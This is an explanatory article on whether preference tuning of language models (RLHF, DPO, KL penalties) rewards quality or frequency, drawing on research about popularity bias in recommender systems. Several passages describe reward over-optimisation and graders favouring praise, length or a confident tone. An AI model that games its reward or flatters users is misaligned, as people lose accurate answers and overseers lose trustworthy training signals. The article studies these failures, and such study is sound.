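# Do preference-tuned language models learn quality or reinforce what was already frequent?

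## How preference tuning works, and why recommender systems are a useful comparison

Preference tuning is a stage in training large language models, which power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People, or AI systems in their place, read two or more responses to the same request and mark the best one. Developers then adjust the model to produce more responses like those marked best. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention when ChatGPT was released in 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts preference tuning as one of three methods that developers now apply after a model's initial training, alongside fine-tuning on example responses and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference tuning is used for much of what a program cannot check, such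 as tone or whether an explanation helps.

Without such a check, the result is hard to interpret. A tuned model might give better responses because the judgements carried information about what makes a response good, or it might just give more of what was already common, if common responses were more likely to be compared and to win. Recommender systems, which pick the films, products or posts a site shows each visitor, raise the same doubt about popular items, and researchers have studied it there for more than a decade.

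### From base model to reference model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y$ of $N$ tokens gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

This number is the response's likelihood. If the three tokens of a short response have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its likelihood is 0.01. The products soon become tiny, so researchers usually report the natural logarithm, in units called nats, which is about −4.6 in this example. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a log-likelihood of about −139 nats. Long responses therefore tend to have lower likelihoods than short ones, whatever their quality. A model also assigns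 some probability to sentences that nobody has ever written, so likelihood is not a count of past occurrences. A response can be "common" in this sense because its patterns are common, even if it has never appeared before.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, most of it from the web. Lambert gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some remarks on the calendar for 2009. This is a reasonable guess at the rest of a web page but a poor answer.

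Supervised fine-tuning deals with that. Developers collect prompts together with good responses and continue the same next-token training on them, usually counting only the model's predictions of the response tokens. InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 13,000 training prompts for this step, with demonstrations from a team of about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Recent projects use far more. Lambert puts the figure for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, at roughly a million examples, most of them generated by other language models.

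### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose developers give the fine-tuned model the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" and sample two responses. The two will normally differ, because sampling is random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Response A is one sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. Response B is a long plan with headings and lists. A grader reads both and picks B.

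One such judgement is weak evidence. In the InstructGPT project, two labelers agreed on which response was better about 73 per cent of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and the labelers judged independently, that rate would mean each of them picked the generally favoured response about 84 per cent of the time. To collect more comparisons at a time, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

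The standard way to turn these judgements into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a score $r$ and that the chance of B beating A depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

B has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when it is one point ahead and 88 per cent when it is two points ahead. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so comparisons alone determine only the differences between scores. Giving each response a single score is also a strong assumption, because such scores cannot represent a circle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) replaces the single score with a general preference probability for each pair of responses.

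Graders cannot judge every response a model might produce, so developers train a reward model to predict their scores. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model whose final layer outputs one number instead of token probabilities. For each pair, training raises the score of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, and adjusts the scores most when the reward model had the order wrong. Ouyang and colleagues tested how far such scores generalise by training reward models on four groups of labelers and testing them on a fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the labelers whose choices they had trained on. Labelers disagree with each other often enough that the models could not have done much better.

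In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model responds to a new prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's token probabilities to make high-scoring responses more likely. This repeats many thousands of times without a human reading the responses. The danger is that the reward model is only an approximation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual failure, in which the score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses levels off or falls.

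Developers therefore add a KL penalty, based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. They save a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and subtract from each response's score an amount that depends on how much more likely the response has become. Suppose the long sleep plan had a log-probability of −310 nats under the reference model and now has one of −290 under the model in training. If the strength of the penalty, β, is 0.05, this 20-nat increase takes one point off the plan's score, which cancels the advantage that gave it a 73 per cent chance of winning. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model.

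The penalty applies to changes from the reference model, so a response that was unlikely and stays just as unlikely adds nothing to it. The penalty becomes large when the tuned model gives substantial probability to text that is very improbable under the reference model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the comparison pairs, raising the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both changes measured from the reference model. This works because the penalised objective has an exact solution that links scores to likelihoods. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF algorithms. According to Lambert, later comparisons mostly found that DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement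 learning, but it is still widely used because it is simple. Over-optimisation remains a risk without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that models trained with DPO and two related methods also got worse once they had moved too far from the reference model.

### Likely under which model?

The reference model is usually the fine-tuned model, not the base model, and the two can differ on which of two responses is more likely. After "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as a quiz page would, while a fine-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris. The KL penalty discourages departures from the fine-tuned model's behavior, regardless of what the base model would do. So an experiment that measures a response's likelihood under the base model does not directly measure the effect of the penalty.

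The probabilities a reference model assigns depend on where its fine-tuning examples came from. InstructGPT's came from contractors. Tülu 3's came partly from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, so its reference model could assign a phrase high probability because other companies' models used it often. Lambert adds that developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as the reference, in which case the reference already reflects previous tuning.

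Further training on pretraining text can also bring back the base model's habits. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had lowered performance on some public benchmarks, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing in more training on the original pretraining text. Their default InstructGPT models include this step, so those models were trained both to stay close to the fine-tuned model and to keep predicting ordinary text.

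### The recommender's problem

On each visit, a recommender selects a few items from its catalogue to show a user and records what the user clicks, buys or rates. It uses these records to estimate which users will want which items, and the estimates determine what it shows next. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) stress in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* that such records are observational, not experimental, because users react only to the items they are shown. Popular items are shown more, so they collect more clicks whether or not they are better. Suppose two films are equally good, and one in ten viewers who see either film listed will click on it. If the site shows the first film 9,000 times and the second 1,000 times, it will log about 900 clicks for the first and 100 for the second, and a system that learns from click counts will then show the first film even more.

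There is field evidence for something like this. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) cites a large test on a North American retailer's site, where the recommender raised sales of niche products but raised sales of popular products more, and the overall diversity of sales fell. However, very few of the 123 papers the survey covers include user studies or field tests, and many simply assume that recommending popular items is bad. Some items are popular because they are better or cheaper, so recommending them often may serve users well.

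Popularity can distort evaluation as well as training. When researchers evaluate a recommender on past logs, they hide some of the recorded interactions and check whether the system predicts them. Most of the hidden interactions also involve popular items, so a system that recommends popular items scores well. *Recommender Systems* (2023) calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Language models face a similar risk when the same kind of grader supplies both the training labels and the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues brought in labelers who had produced none of the training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT to the untuned GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned only one team's quirks, but both groups may have shared a taste, for instance for familiar phrasing. Settling this requires a measure of quality, meaning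 how well a response serves its purpose, that depends on neither the grader being tested nor the response's likelihood.

### How far the comparison holds

The parts of the two systems correspond roughly as follows.

| Recommender system | Preference tuning |
|---|---|
| Item | Response |
| User and their history | Prompt, together with the grader |
| Click or purchase | Preference label |
| Display policy (the rule that selects what to show) | The model that generated the responses |
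| Popularity from outside the system | Likelihood under the base model |
| Retraining on new logs | Further tuning on new outputs |

The row on outside popularity refers to popularity that items have independently of the recommender. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) distinguishes this from the popularity that a recommender creates. For example, listeners seek out famous musicians on a streaming service with or without a recommendation. Phrases and formats that are common on the web have a similar advantage when preference tuning begins.

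The mathematics carries over easily between the two fields. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2024) runs the mapping in the opposite direction, treating the user's history as the prompt and the item as the response, and starts from the same Bradley-Terry model. The row on clicks is a weaker match. *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025) describes a system for suggesting search queries. Its developers tuned it on logs, using clicked suggestions as the chosen responses and unclicked ones as the rejected. The gains were moderate and unreliable, which the paper attributes to noise in the clicks. Training on predicted click rates instead of raw clicks gave consistent improvements. The developers also found a significant gap between what annotators preferred and what users clicked, so a finding about graders' labels may not hold for clicks, or vice versa.

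The main difference is that a grader sees both responses, whereas a user of a recommender system never sees most of the catalogue. A missing click may therefore mean only that the item never appeared on the screen, while a losing response was rejected in a direct comparison. If every viewer in the film example saw both films side by side, the gap of 900 clicks to 100 would disappear.

Exposure, meaning whether a response reaches someone who can judge it, still matters before grading begins, because graders compare only responses that some model generated. In the InstructGPT project, most of the compared responses came from the fine-tuned models, so an excellent response that those models almost never produced would almost never have reached a grader. Lambert similarly notes that a chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown with it, and all of them may be wrong.

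Recommenders also have a known bias from which alternatives they show together. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) cites earlier work showing that an item's record suffers if the system tends to show it next to popular competitors, and that discrete choice models, which treat a click as a choice among the options on display, reduce the problem. Bradley-Terry is the simplest such model, with two options, so preference tuning already includes part of this correction. A response's score drops less when it loses to a strong opponent than to a weak one, provided that the scores are roughly right. But a film may be shown alongside thousands of others, while a given response usually appears in only one pair or a handful. Its score therefore depends mostly on what the reward model estimates from similar responses, and rare kinds of response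 have few of those.

Does preference tuning make responses more likely because they are good, or because they were already likely in the model, common in the comparisons or familiar to the judges? Where frequency plays a part, which corrections developed for recommender systems would also work for language models?

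## When is being frequent evidence of being good?

A response can be frequent in four senses. The model may have given it a high probability before preference tuning. Similar responses may make up much of the comparison data. Most graders may favour it. Or the model may produce it often during reinforcement learning, so that training repeatedly adjusts its probability. The four often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse.

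A response can be rare at one stage of training and common at another. Suppose that when someone asks how to sleep better, the reference model lists tips in most samples, but in 2 of every 100 it asks whether the trouble is falling asleep or waking in the night. To learn what graders think of this question, the developers pay contractors to write more responses like it, which then appear in a third of the comparison pairs. Four in five graders prefer the question to a list of tips. Reinforcement learning starts from the reference model, so the model asks the question in only 2 per cent of its attempts at first, but may ask it in most of them by the end. None of these frequencies measures whether the question helps people sleep better.

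Developers want tuning to follow the share of graders who favour a response, which is different from how often the response appears in text. If graders prefer the question to the tips in four comparisons out of five, the Bradley-Terry model scores the question 1.4 points higher, and a tuned model that asks it more often is doing what the graders wanted. It would be more worrying if the graders had picked the question because it resembled text they had often seen, or if training had favoured it because the model already produced it often.

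### Measuring quality separately

To tell these cases apart, researchers need a measure of quality that is independent of both likelihood and the grader being tested, so that a rare response can rank above a common one. But they often use a reward model's score as the measure of quality, as Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*.

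Automatic checks are the measure of quality that depends least on how frequent an answer is. A program can run generated code against tests or compare an arithmetic answer with the known one, and familiar wording doesn't affect the result. But checking that a proof is correct doesn't measure whether it is readable, and no program can grade advice on sleep this way.

Expert ratings cover more than ordinary readers' ratings do. A sleep physician may know that a remedy most readers would like doesn't work. But experts are expensive and disagree with each other, and they have read so much conventional prose in their field that they may give some credit for familiarity. Raters also find it hard to judge one property without being influenced by another. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) reports that crowdworkers gave a varied set of responses low marks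 for variety when the responses were poor. To correct for this, the study had workers rate the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when rating variety. An expert could likewise mark accuracy before commenting on style.

The third usual measure is held-out human choices, such as those of the InstructGPT labelers who supplied no training data. These choices can be used to evaluate any kind of response, and for a poem or a joke they may be close to what quality means. They are also a reasonable standard for testing an AI judge. But they cannot reveal a preference for familiar text if the held-out labelers share it with the labelers who supplied the training data.

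### When popular songs are good songs

The best-known experiment on popularity and quality used held-out choices of this kind. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The study measured a song's quality by its share of this group's downloads, so the measure reflected the participants' existing tastes as well as the song's merits.

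Everyone else also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The site randomly assigned these people to eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so the same market developed eight times. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random positions in a grid, then with the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

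Downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the group that chose independently, and the ranked column increased the inequality further. Success also became less predictable. A song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Better songs did better on average, and the best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. So a song's popularity in one world was decent evidence of its quality at the extremes but poor evidence in the middle.

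False popularity could also become real. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) describes a follow-up with 12,207 participants in which researchers inverted the songs' true popularity on the site. Most songs then became popular or unpopular in line with the false figures, but the market as a whole did not end up inverted.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the Music Lab data and found that other people's choices affected whether participants listened to a song, but not whether they downloaded it after listening. In preference tuning, a grader who has to read both responses is like someone who has already listened. The Music Lab effect should therefore be weak within a single comparison and stronger in the choice of which responses to compare. The experiment cannot rule out that familiarity changes the judgement itself,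 since nobody had heard the songs before.

Popularity can help people find good items. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, simulated a million successive choices among items with known quality between 0 and 1. Some choices followed popularity, and the rest were made in proportion to quality. The average quality of the chosen items was about 0.67 when no choices followed popularity and 0.50 when all of them did. It was highest when about 40 per cent of choices followed popularity and, among those choices, the tenth most popular item was a tenth as likely to be picked as the most popular one. A single choice made in proportion to quality often lands on a mediocre item, whereas a popularity count combines many such choices. But when the popularity-driven choices went almost entirely to the top few items, which items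 stayed at the top depended on early luck.

*Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) presents a related model in which users can pick out the best item only within a random subset. A small effort to compare items, combined with a sensible use of popularity, was enough to make the popularity and quality rankings match perfectly. These markets are idealised, but a grader comparing a few sampled responses makes much the same sort of effort.

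### Why counts mislead and averages often don't

Cañamares and Castells (2018), in *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, worked out when a recommender that shows everyone the same list can trust popularity. They defined popularity as an item's number of positive ratings. To give one, a user has to discover the item, like it and decide to rate it. Writing $i$ for the item, "rated" for the event that a user has rated it and "liked" for the event that the user likes it, popularity is proportional to

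$$P(\text{rated}, \text{liked} \mid i) = P(\text{rated} \mid \text{liked}, i)\, P(\text{liked} \mid i)$$

The last factor is the share of users who like the item, which a good ranking should follow. If the chance that a user rates an item depends only on whether they like it, the preceding factor is the same for every item, and ranking by popularity gives the best possible order. This holds whether people are more inclined to rate what they like or what they dislike.

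Marketing breaks this condition. Suppose 60 per cent of users would like film A and 30 per cent would like film B, but marketing brings A to only 50 people and B to 200, regardless of their taste. If everyone who sees a film rates it, A collects 30 positive ratings and B collects 60, so ranking by count puts the worse film first. Ranking by average rating, meaning the share of ratings that are positive, still puts A first, by 60 per cent to 30.

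| What determines whether a user rates an item | Ranking by number of positive ratings | Ranking by average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the user likes it | Best possible | Best possible |
| Only which item it is | From nearly best to no better than random | Best possible |
| Both | Any result; slightly better than random on average | Any result; better than the count on average |

The averages in the last row come from a simulation that treated all combinations of the underlying probabilities as equally likely. In real markets, some combinations may be more likely than others, so Cañamares and Castells also collected data. They drew about 1,000 tracks at random from the music service Deezer and assigned them at random to about 1,000 crowdworkers, who listened to roughly 100 tracks each and said whether they liked each one and whether they had heard it before. Ranking by popularity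 looked good when tested only on ratings of tracks that people already knew, which resemble the data that recommenders usually learn from. On the random sample, it did slightly worse than recommending tracks at random, and ranking by average rating did better than ranking by popularity.

A Bradley-Terry score is more like an average rating than a count of ratings. It depends on how often a response wins and against which opponents, so appearing often in the comparison data should not by itself raise a response's score. Appearing often does make the score more reliable, since averages over a few ratings are so erratic that Cañamares and Castells had to smooth them.

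Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil*, try to keep the benign part of popularity, which comes from an item's quality, and remove the harmful part, which comes from conformity, when people click on something because others did. They sorted the items in several datasets into 30 groups by popularity, and in many of the datasets the more popular groups had higher average ratings. Among individual items, there was almost no relation. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, was 0.04 between popularity and average rating for films on the Chinese site Douban, −0.06 for CDs on Amazon and −0.03 on the review site Ciao. The groups covered equal ranges of popularity, so a group with a handful of hits could count for as much as one with thousands of obscure items.

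Zhao and colleagues separated quality from conformity by assuming that an item's quality stays fixed while conformity rises and fades with recent clicks. Their system, TIDE, estimates both from the times of past clicks and can leave conformity out of its recommendations. It predicted clicks better than the rival methods on almost every measure when it included conformity, but was better at finding items that users would rate highly when it left conformity out. On the Douban data, its precision for the top three picks was 46 per cent without conformity, against 39 per cent with it and 44 per cent for a standard recommender.

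Clicks and liking clearly differ here, but the assumption about time is open to doubt. Many items were rated lower while they were most popular, which fits conformity but would also happen if a burst of attention brought in people outside an item's natural audience. TIDE's quality estimates also had rank correlations of only 0.08 to 0.13 with average ratings. And the method has no obvious counterpart for a single response under a fixed language model, because the response's likelihood doesn't change over time.

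### Likelihood and the quality of text

A model trained on human writing should give high probability to text that resembles human writing, but the most probable text was not rated the best in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020). In that study, 146 crowdworkers rated 100 machine-written continuations that covered a wide range of likelihoods. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 nats and then fell.

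Their examples include continuations of a complaint about a company's phone menu. One with a log-likelihood of −229 nats was a string of broken names and symbols, one at −86 was a sensible remark about the company's excuses, and one at −23 repeated the complaint. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of ordinary samples were more likely than the turning point, so normal sampling rarely produces such repetition. The danger arises when a procedure searches for the most probable text. Likelihood was a fair guide to quality over most of the range that models sample from.

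The most probable outcome can be very unusual. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a log-probability of −51 nats. Almost every real sequence has around 60 heads. Each of these sequences is less likely, with a log-probability near −67 nats, but there are far more of them. Human writing likewise contains a fairly steady proportion of words that were not the most likely choice.

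Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, turned this into a hypothesis about readers. A text's negative log-probability measures how much information it carries, and the average over a model's own samples is the model's entropy. They proposed that text with far less information than the entropy is dull, because the reader could have guessed it, and that text with far more is hard to follow. They collected human ratings of more than 3,000 stories and news summaries, some written by people and others generated in several ways. Highly rated texts clustered around the entropy, and poorly rated ones tended to carry much less information. The pattern remained after dividing by length, so it was not due only to short texts being more probable.

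Both studies used models from 2019, and neither tested answers to users' requests. They also provide little evidence about repeated use. As Zhang and colleagues observe, "I don't know" is common in conversation and often a good reply. But a chatbot that gives it on every turn is useless, and raters who judge one response at a time cannot detect that repetition.

Less predictable text from a preference-tuned model can still be worse. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) wanted pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability, written by Zephyr, an open model tuned with DPO. Asking Zephyr for improbable stories did not make them less predictable. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, did. But the four higher-temperature stories they read blind scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the ordinary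 stories paired with them all scored 5. One higher-temperature story described a river on a map and then asked why the river was missing from it. The researchers also paired stories sampled without raising the temperature that happened to differ in predictability, and two of the four less predictable ones scored 1 and 2. The two researchers rated the stories themselves and preferred the more predictable one in six of all eight pairs.

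Eight pairs is a very small sample, and half were chosen as extreme cases. Still, a grader who preferred the familiar story in these pairs might just have been choosing the one that made sense.

After tuning, outputs that score higher on measured quality can be less likely under the original model. Tan and colleagues proved that, for a model that exactly solves the KL-penalised objective, large batches of output with a higher average reward have a lower average log-likelihood under the model before tuning. When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.05, each extra point of average reward lowers the average log-likelihood by about 20 nats. They found the same trade-off in openly available RLHF models, where changing the sampling method could raise one average at the expense of the other. But they measured quality by the reward score, and the result follows from the form of the objective whatever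 that score measures, so it isn't evidence that better answers are generally rarer.

### Three tests

To find out what preferences follow, one can compare two responses to the same prompt and record the differences between them in quality, $\Delta Q$, and in log-likelihood, $\Delta L$. A simple model of the grader's choice is

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(a\,\Delta Q + b\,\Delta L)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model and both differences are A's value minus B's.

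In the equal-quality test, both responses in a pair have the same quality ($\Delta Q = 0$). If the likelier response still wins more often, $b$ is positive and the grader has a typicality bias. In the equal-likelihood test, both responses are equally likely ($\Delta L = 0$), and $a$ is positive if the better one wins more often. A grader can respond to both quality and likelihood, so a positive result on one test does not determine the result of the other. Both tests apply to people, reward models and AI judges.

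Errors in measuring quality can produce a false positive in the equal-quality test. Suppose an expert who marks roughly gives two answers 7 out of 10. If likelier answers tend to be slightly better, the likelier one is probably slightly better, and a grader who notices the difference will seem to be rewarding likelihood. Using checked answers or several independent ratings reduces the problem. An experiment also has to state which model supplied the likelihoods and compare responses of similar length. It has to stay within the range of likelihoods that models normally produce, because the relation with quality reverses at the highest likelihoods.

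The reversal test checks whether tuning makes the better response more likely than the worse one on prompts where it started out less likely. If the reference model gives the worse response a log-likelihood of −60 nats and the better one −63, the better one is about 20 times less likely. If tuning cut that to 5 times, the model would have improved but would still usually choose the worse of the two. Even if graders always recognise the better response, tuning may not reverse the order, because the tuned model also depends on where it started and which responses it sampled.

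Tuning may also teach something that is neither good nor frequent. Suppose the reference model almost never praises the user's question, and graders like praise even though it adds nothing to the answer. Given two equally good and equally likely responses, graders would then tend to prefer the one with more praise, so the formula would need a third term. Extra length and a confident tone can have the same effect. If tuning makes praise common, a researcher who looks only at the tuned model might conclude that tuning reinforced a frequent habit. The reference model's probabilities would show that praise was rare before tuning.

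## What the training objective does with the reference model's probabilities

For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, we can calculate exactly how much a response's probability before tuning matters afterward, if training reaches the best result the objective allows.

### The optimum

For a prompt $x$, training looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

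The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which is β times the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the model's own responses, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model.

To find the maximum, take each response's reference probability, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by the sum of these products over all possible responses, $Z(x)$, so that the results add up to 1:

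$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Putting that expression into $J$ makes the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training cannot change $Z(x)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the optimal model is $\pi^*$. It gives each response a probability proportional to the response's reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

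Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. But it drops out when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

After tuning, the log-odds of A against B equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive most of the results in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* from this equation. Changing β changes the weight on the reward difference, but the reference log-odds always count in full.

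The equation also works for groups of responses that share a reward, using each group's total probability instead of a single response's. The group version is often more useful for long responses, because each one has a tiny probability.

### How much better a rare response has to be

Suppose a user asks for a name for a black cat. The reference model answers "Shadow" with probability 0.20 and "Inkwell" with probability 0.002, so Shadow is 100 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the two names become equally likely after training when Inkwell's reward exceeds Shadow's by 4.6 times β. At β = 0.1, the required gap is 0.46 points, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that graders prefer Inkwell in about 61 per cent of comparisons. At β = 1, the gap is 4.6 points, and graders must prefer Inkwell in about 99 per cent of comparisons.

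| β | Lead Inkwell needs to draw level | Share of graders who must prefer Inkwell | Result if 73% prefer Inkwell (a one-point lead) | Result if the rewards are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 99% | Shadow 37 times as likely | Shadow 100 times as likely |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 91% | Shadow 14 times as likely | Shadow 100 times as likely |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 61% | Inkwell 220 times as likely | Shadow 100 times as likely |
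| 0.05 | 0.23 | 56% | Inkwell about 5 million times as likely | Shadow 100 times as likely |

At β = 0.1, a response that starts out a hundred times less likely than another can become equally likely if a modest majority of graders prefer it. If Inkwell's reward is one point higher than that of every other name, including Shadow, its probability rises from 0.2 per cent to 98 per cent at the optimum. So the penalty doesn't stop a rare but better response from becoming the usual one, as long as the reward model scores it higher.

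When the rewards are equal, Shadow stays 100 times as likely however small β gets, because lowering β only magnifies differences in reward. Equal rewards are common in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0.

The percentages in the table assume rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale. Doubling both the rewards and β leaves the optimum unchanged, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

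### DPO's implicit reward

DPO applies the same formula in reverse. Every model is the optimum for some reward, and solving for that reward gives

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

plus a constant that is the same for all responses to the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry model, where the constant cancels. Training then adjusts the language model until the implicit rewards predict the graders' choices.

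A response's implicit reward is positive only if the response has become more likely than it was under the reference model. Suppose that partway through training, the probability of the name Inkwell has risen from 0.002 to 0.02 while that of Shadow has stayed at 0.20. At β = 0.1, Inkwell's implicit reward is 0.23 and Shadow's is 0, which implies a 56 per cent chance that graders prefer Inkwell. Yet the model still produces Shadow ten times as often. Subtracting the reference log-probability removes the names' earlier frequency from the score, but that frequency still affects how often each name is sampled.

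In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) measured the gap between the responses a tuned model scores highly and those it tends to generate. They used DPO to tune two seven-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral 7B and the other Tülu 2, on about 64,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4 had scored. On held-out pairs, they measured how often the better response had the higher implicit reward and how often it had the higher likelihood under the tuned model. They also ran the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. They used the version that corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. The table gives the results for the Mistral model.

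| β | Implicit reward higher for the better response | Likelihood higher for the better response | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | – | 43.5% | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.0 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.3 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.1 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.3 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.4 |

At β = 0.1, the implicit reward predicted GPT-4's preferences considerably better than chance, but the model's likelihoods did not. This happened because the log-odds equation holds for implicit rewards throughout DPO training, not only at the optimum. A better response that starts out less likely therefore stays less likely until its lead in implicit reward exceeds β times the initial gap in log-probability, measured in nats. Before tuning, the likelihoods did worse than chance, perhaps because the responses GPT-4 favoured tended to be longer.

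### Choosing β and the reference model

A lower β let the likelihoods follow the preferences more closely, but Liu and colleagues also found that quality fell once β became too small. The Mistral model scored best at 0.01 and Tülu 2 at 0.02, well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for both. At 0.005 the Mistral model got worse and Tülu 2 broke down altogether. A small β led to extreme changes in the probabilities of particular tokens, which the researchers think made the models unstable.

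Liu and colleagues also tried removing the reference model and using the tuned model's likelihood itself as the reward, but this did not beat DPO at its best β. They then tried two stronger models as the reference. A stronger reference could improve results, but only when it resembled the model being trained, probably in its architecture or pretraining text.

When the original fine-tuned model isn't available, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) recommends making a reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses in the comparison data. This raises the probability of patterns that are common in those responses before DPO begins, and DPO's implicit reward doesn't count that increase.

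Another option is to tune in rounds, using each round's result as the reference model for the next. Two full rounds with the same rewards multiply the reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ twice, which has the same effect as halving β. If Shadow and Inkwell are equally good, the ratio of their probabilities is still 100 to 1 after any number of rounds.

*SAGE*, a method for training models to reason, instead changes the reference during training, using signals such as the model's uncertainty. This is meant to keep the penalty's protection without concentrating learning on the strategies a model already uses most.

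### Preserving an imbalance and amplifying it

Suppose Shadow and Inkwell are equally good and every other name is one point worse. At β = 0.1 the optimum gives Shadow a probability of 99 per cent and Inkwell 1 per cent. Tuning has made both names about five times as likely by taking probability from the worse ones, and it has preserved the 100 to 1 ratio that already existed between them. Someone who reads only the tuned model's output will see almost nothing but Shadow and may wrongly conclude that tuning favoured it over Inkwell because it was frequent.

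Amplification would mean that the probability ratio between two equally good responses grows beyond 100 to 1. The KL penalty cannot cause this by itself, because for any given total probability of the two responses, the penalty is smallest when their ratio is the same as in the reference model.

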